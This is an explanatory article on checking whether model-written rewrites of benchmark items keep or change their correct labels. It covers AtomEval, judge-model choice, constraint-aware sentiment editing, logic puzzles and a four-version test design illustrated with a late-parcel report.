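The aim is to keep the original false claim, so being true doesn't help a rewrite pass. GPT-4.1's rewrite passes because it keeps the claim that the film was an American production made in 2010, using "insider reports" as the source. Mistral-7B's rewrite fails because it changes the year to 2007.

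To test AtomEval, two annotators judged 400 rewrites, 40 from each combination of model and style, and found 180 valid. AtomEval accepted 210, of which 170 were valid. The share of invalid items was 55% among all the rewrites and 19% among those AtomEval accepted, but it also rejected 10 valid rewrites. Cen and colleagues also tested AtomEval with parts removed. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

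| Check | Rewrites accepted | Valid among them | Invalid share | Valid rewrites lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 180 | 55% | 0 |
| Full AtomEval | 210 | 170 | 19% | 10 |
| Without splitting the claim into statements | 278 | 168 | 40% | 12 |
| Without the entailment model and rules | 188 | 136 | 28% | 44 |

Judging the whole rewrite at once let through 110 invalid items, compared with 40 for the full check. This suggests that asking a model "Does this still mean the same?" is a poor substitute for checking the statements one by one.

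An invalid share of 19% is still high. If all of those items were mislabelled on a two-answer test, a model with 95% accuracy would score about 78%. The share left after the check also depends on how many invalid rewrites the writer produces. AtomEval accepted 94% of the valid rewrites and 18% of the invalid ones, which cut the ratio of invalid to valid items to about a fifth of what it was. If only 20% of the original rewrites had been invalid, the same check would have left about 5%.

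### What the check ignores

AtomEval checks whether a rewrite contains the original statements, so a rewrite can add anything and still pass. In one rewrite that passed, *Danger UXB* shares its name with a British television series and "refers to a type of desk". Passing it is right for Cen and colleagues' purpose because the false claim is still there.

Accepting any rewrite that contains the required statements would be a mistake for the parcel report. Suppose the test maker requires two statements, that the parcel was due by 7 March and that the courier delivered it on 10 March. The version with the extended deadline contains both, so it passes, although the parcel is on time and the label is "late". The minimal edit also passes, because the check doesn't detect a leftover "three days early" that contradicts the dates.

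The test maker therefore also needs to list everything in the rewrite that doesn't follow from the intended facts. The list would include "The sender had extended the deadline", and a person could read it faster than the whole report. AtomEval already flags additions, though it doesn't reject a rewrite for them. In the audit, it flagged 81% of the rewrites where annotators had found an addition unsupported by the evidence, so this check would still miss some.

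The check also depends on splitting the text correctly. Cen and colleagues' model did this for 94% of 400 texts, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 with only a prompt. But they had trained their model on hand-annotated rewrites in the same five styles, and all the claims were short. Other texts can be much harder. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), the fact extractor worked on about 97% of sentences made from templates but only about 44% of messier ones, some of which contained several values or badly made edits.

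### Choosing the model that judges the label

A test maker can skip the individual statements and ask a second model for the answer to the edited item. If it gives the intended answer, the item stays. The result then depends on which model does the judging, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth or Twist?*

They had five models edit news items, film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs to change the label, using two editing methods. Fifteen models then judged the results, and 90 people labelled a sample of 45 items for each combination of dataset, writer and method. The table shows how often each judge found that the label had changed when Qwen2.5-14B was the writer and used one of the methods. (The paper describes its published gaps as the judge's rate minus the people's, but some rates would then exceed 100%, so these figures assume the reverse.)

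| Judge | Relation to the writer | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 63% | 86% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Same design, trained on another model's output | 64% | 87% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 67% | 86% | 79% |
| BERT | Unrelated, trained on the dataset | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| RoBERTa | Unrelated, trained on the dataset | 41% | 82% | 61% |
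| Phi4-14B | Unrelated, not trained on the dataset | 70% | 85% | 86% |
| Mistral-Large | Unrelated, not trained on the dataset | 57% | 86% | 78% |
| People | | 84% | 58% | 100% |

With BERT as the judge, 38% of the edits to the same news items would count as successful, compared with 70% with Phi4. Across all writers and datasets, the most reliable judges were unrelated to the writer and had not been trained on the dataset. They came closest to the human result 2.17 times as often as they came furthest from it. This ratio was 0.83 for judges trained on another model's output and 0.54 for unrelated judges trained on the dataset.

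The judges trained on a dataset were generally the most accurate on its unedited items. BERT scored 95% on unedited news items and Phi4 about 80%. BERT may have done poorly on the edited items because it had learned the dataset's superficial cues, many of which survive a small edit.

Even the best kind of judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The judges usually found fewer changed labels than people did for news and sentence pairs but more for film reviews, so a test maker can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount.

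The human figures are uncertain too. The readers agreed with one another only moderately, and they judged that the label had changed in every sampled sentence pair, whichever model had written it. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. The measure is also lenient, because any label other than the old one counts as a change. If an edit is meant to change "neither" to "contradicts" and a reader answers "follows", the edit counts as a success, but a test that gives "contradicts" as the correct answer would be mislabeled.

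Some edits leave a text with no clear correct label. For example, Llama 3 70B edited a report on a baseball game to turn it into business news. In the edited version, the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals", and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market by beating the New York Mets. A reader could label this sport because of the people and teams, or business because of the inserted words, so changing the judge wouldn't settle the label. The test maker should improve the edit or discard the item.

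### Changing one opinion and keeping the others

A test maker can specify in advance what must change and what must stay the same, rather than only checking the finished text. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) does this for reviews that give opinions on several parts of a product. For example, an edit to "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" might have to reverse the opinion of the battery without affecting the opinion of the screen, as in "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull".

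Their program finds the words that express the target opinion, has a language model rewrite only those words, and repairs the grammar. It keeps the result only if the target opinion has reversed and every other opinion is the same. The new sentence must also be fluent, close to the original in wording and meaning, and free of contradictions such as a trackpad that is "poor and smooth". The table compares the full method with simpler ones. All figures are percentages of the edits that each method kept.

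| Method | Target opinion reversed | Other opinions unchanged | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with opposites | 76.4 | 61.8 | 46.7 |
| Rewriting from a prompt alone | 84.8 | 64.2 | 14.6 |
| Full method | 92.4 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Full method, other opinions not checked | 94.1 | 69.6 | 8.4 |
| Full method, contradictions not checked | 92.7 | 90.4 | 13.8 |

Rewriting from a prompt reversed the target opinion fairly often but also disturbed the other opinions in more than a third of cases. Without the check on other opinions, the full method reversed the target slightly more often but disturbed the other opinions far more. A test maker who measured only whether the target had changed would therefore wrongly choose the version without the check.

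Rafiuddin and colleagues don't report the share of edits that met both requirements. If both percentages refer to the same edits, that share must be at least 83.5% (92.4 + 91.1 − 100). But they used a classifier to judge whether the opinions had changed, and they leave human validation to future work. The study by Wang and colleagues is a reason to treat such figures with caution.

This method needs a list of what has to stay the same. Product reviews in these datasets come with one, because annotators have already marked each part of the product and the opinion of it. For the parcel report, the test maker would have to write the list:

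- the delivery date must change to 10 March
- "three days early" must change to fit the new date
- the deadline must stay at 7 March, with no extension or exception
- the customer must still sign for the parcel

The third requirement rules out the extended deadline, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand. Even then, a language model might write that the courier first tried to deliver the parcel on 6 March and found nobody at home. This leaves the deadline unchanged, but a reader might say the parcel wasn't late.

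### Fixing the facts before writing the text

If the test maker records the facts before creating the text, a program can calculate the correct answer from them. For the parcel report, the program would store the deadline and the delivery date, then work out the label and the phrase "three days late". When the test maker changes the delivery date, the program recalculates everything that depends on it. EditPropBench used this kind of record to find the sentences that an edit should affect.

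Logic puzzles suit this approach particularly well. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight."

A program solves the puzzle by trying all four combinations. If both were knights, Oliver's statement would be false. If both were knaves, Jacob's would be true. If only Jacob were a knight, his statement would be false. The remaining possibility, that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave, fits both statements.

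More generally, let *Bᵢ* be true if person *i* is a knight, and let *Sᵢ* be that person's statement. A solution must satisfy

(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*Bₙ* ⇔ *Sₙ*)

Each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 256 for eight people, so a computer can check them all.

To make a label-changing edit, the program replaces one person's statement or one detail in it, then solves the puzzle again. It keeps the edit only if the new puzzle has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the old one. Changing "Jacob is a knave" to "Jacob is a knight" in Oliver's statement meets this condition, because the only solution is now that both are knights. In 2,000 attempts per puzzle, the program found a suitable one-detail change for only 76% of the two-person puzzles, but for every puzzle with seven or eight people.

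The program can also change only the wording, for example by renaming the characters or reordering their statements. The answer stays the same because the underlying puzzle hasn't changed. One of these changes makes knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers. The label is still correct, but models the researchers had trained on ordinary puzzles solved almost none of these puzzles. The models may have been relying on the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave", so a low score here doesn't show that a model can't do the logic.

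### When a language model writes from the facts

Puzzles made from templates are repetitive and contain little besides the facts. For more natural text, a test maker can have a language model write it from the list of facts. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) does this for tests of how well AI assistants remember past conversations. Makers of these tests usually write the conversations first and extract the answers afterwards. Spencer cites an audit of one such test, LoCoMo, that found serious errors in 99 of its 1,540 answers.

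Spencer's program instead first creates a timeline for a fictional person. The timeline records when each fact starts and stops being true, and whether the assistant learns it from a chat or an email. A language model then writes the chats and emails from a list of facts for each event. Another step checks that every listed fact appears in the text, and regenerates the text if one is missing. The program takes the questions and answers from the timeline, so the model's wording doesn't affect them.

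The text still has to support those answers, so Spencer gave a model all the chats and emails and had it answer every question. It answered 215 of 220 correctly, and Spencer removed the other five. The only evidence for those five came from someone else, such as a relative who had sent an email, and the model did not state it as fact. The answers were correct according to the timeline, but a careful reader of the emails could reasonably decline to give them.

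Like AtomEval, Spencer's check tests for missing facts but not for added ones. The question-answering step exposed one case where the writer had invented something, but it would miss others because a model can give the expected answer even if the text contains an invented detail. Spencer proposes checking for both missing and unsupported facts in future work.

Wording can also make a change of fact unclear. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) generates 530 questions from templates and dated statements. In one item, Jamie says "I work remote" and later "I just switched to working in-office", so the current answer is clear. Other items pair a statement with later behaviour that doesn't fit it, without stating that the earlier statement is out of date. If Jamie had mentioned only a long drive to the office, the timeline might record a permanent change, but a reader could think Jamie had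 gone in for one meeting.

### Four versions of the same text

None of these methods shows whether a model's mistake comes from the new fact, the new wording or a clash between the fact and the text around it. To separate these causes, a test maker can write all four combinations of old or new fact and old or new wording. Each version below follows the sentence "The parcel was due by Friday 7 March."

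| | Old fact, label "no" | New fact, label "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | **Original:** The courier delivered it on Tuesday 4 March, three days early. | **Minimal edit:** The courier delivered it on Monday 10 March, three days early. |
| New wording | **Paraphrase:** The customer received it on Tuesday 4 March, three days ahead of the deadline. | **Rewrite:** The customer received it on Monday 10 March, three days past the deadline. |

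The same language model should reword both versions, since otherwise a difference in style could reveal the label. One way to keep the versions alike is to have the model write the passage once, with blanks for the date and each phrase that depends on it. A program then fills in the blanks from the stored facts. The words around the blanks have to suit both dates. For example, "Luckily, the customer received it on" would sound wrong in the late version.

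Suppose that two models get these invented accuracy scores on a large set of reports:

| | Original | Minimal edit | Paraphrase | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 92% | 85% |
| Model B | 95% | 78% | 92% | 75% |

The difference in score between the original and the paraphrase shows the effect of rewording alone, which is three points for each model. The difference between the paraphrase and the rewrite shows the effect of the new fact in a coherent text, which is seven points for model A and 17 for model B.

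Between the original and the minimal edit, the fact changes and the text also starts to contradict itself. Model A loses 25 points here and model B loses 17. Subtracting the effect of the new fact in a coherent text gives an estimate of how much the contradiction matters:

(original − minimal edit) − (paraphrase − rewrite)

The difference is 25 − 7 = 18 points for model A and 17 − 17 = 0 for model B. On a test with only minimal edits, model A would rank below model B, although it is better at using the new date in a coherent report. A test with only rewrites would not reveal model A's difficulty with contradictory reports.

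The 18 points don't show how the contradiction misled model A. The model may have treated the new date as a typing error, or it may have read "three days early" and ignored the dates. Another pair of reports, one for each date, without any such phrase would test whether it can compare the dates.

Measuring small effects requires many texts. With model A's scores on 200 reports, the estimate of 18 points has a standard error of about five points if the four scores are independent. The error is probably smaller in practice, because the versions come from the same reports and some reports are harder than others in every version. If the scores were independent, an effect of five points would need more than 700 reports to be twice its standard error.

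### Where people still need to check

The subtraction is meaningful only if the labels are right. If an extended deadline made the labels wrong in 10% of the rewrites, and the other versions were labeled correctly, the rewrite score would fall and the new fact would seem harder to use than it is. The estimated effect of the contradiction would be too small.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) also presents each scenario in four versions. In one scenario, an assistant has to book a room, and a calendar shows that Room B is the correct choice in all four versions. Only the assistant's stored memory varies, and in one version it is out of date. The researchers read all 300 basic scenarios to confirm that each had a single correct action. They made the scenarios from templates, so reading the basic version reveals most possible errors. When a language model has reworded a text, someone needs to read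 the new wording too.

Readers should answer the question from the text alone, without seeing the label or a model's explanation. They should be able to say that the text doesn't settle the question, since forcing a "yes" or "no" would hide the items with no clear answer. Different people should read the different versions of a text, because someone who has just read one version may notice the edit in another and guess its purpose.

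The likely faults differ between versions. The minimal edit still contains "three days early", which may leave readers unsure of the answer. If it does, a model that answers "no" shouldn't be marked wrong. The paraphrase may have made the deadline vague. The main risks in the rewrite are an added exception and a statement that depends on the date but still fits the old one.

If one version of a report has a doubtful label, the test maker should remove all four versions from the comparison. Otherwise the four scores would cover different sets of reports, which could account for some of the difference between them. Reports in which many statements depend on the key fact will be removed more often than others, so the remaining scores will be weaker evidence about such reports.

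On a very large test, people may be able to read only a sample. If they find no wrong labels in 100 randomly chosen rewrites, the true rate of wrong labels could still be about 3%. The sample should include answers that were scored as correct, since a model that makes the same mistake as the writer will match a wrong label.
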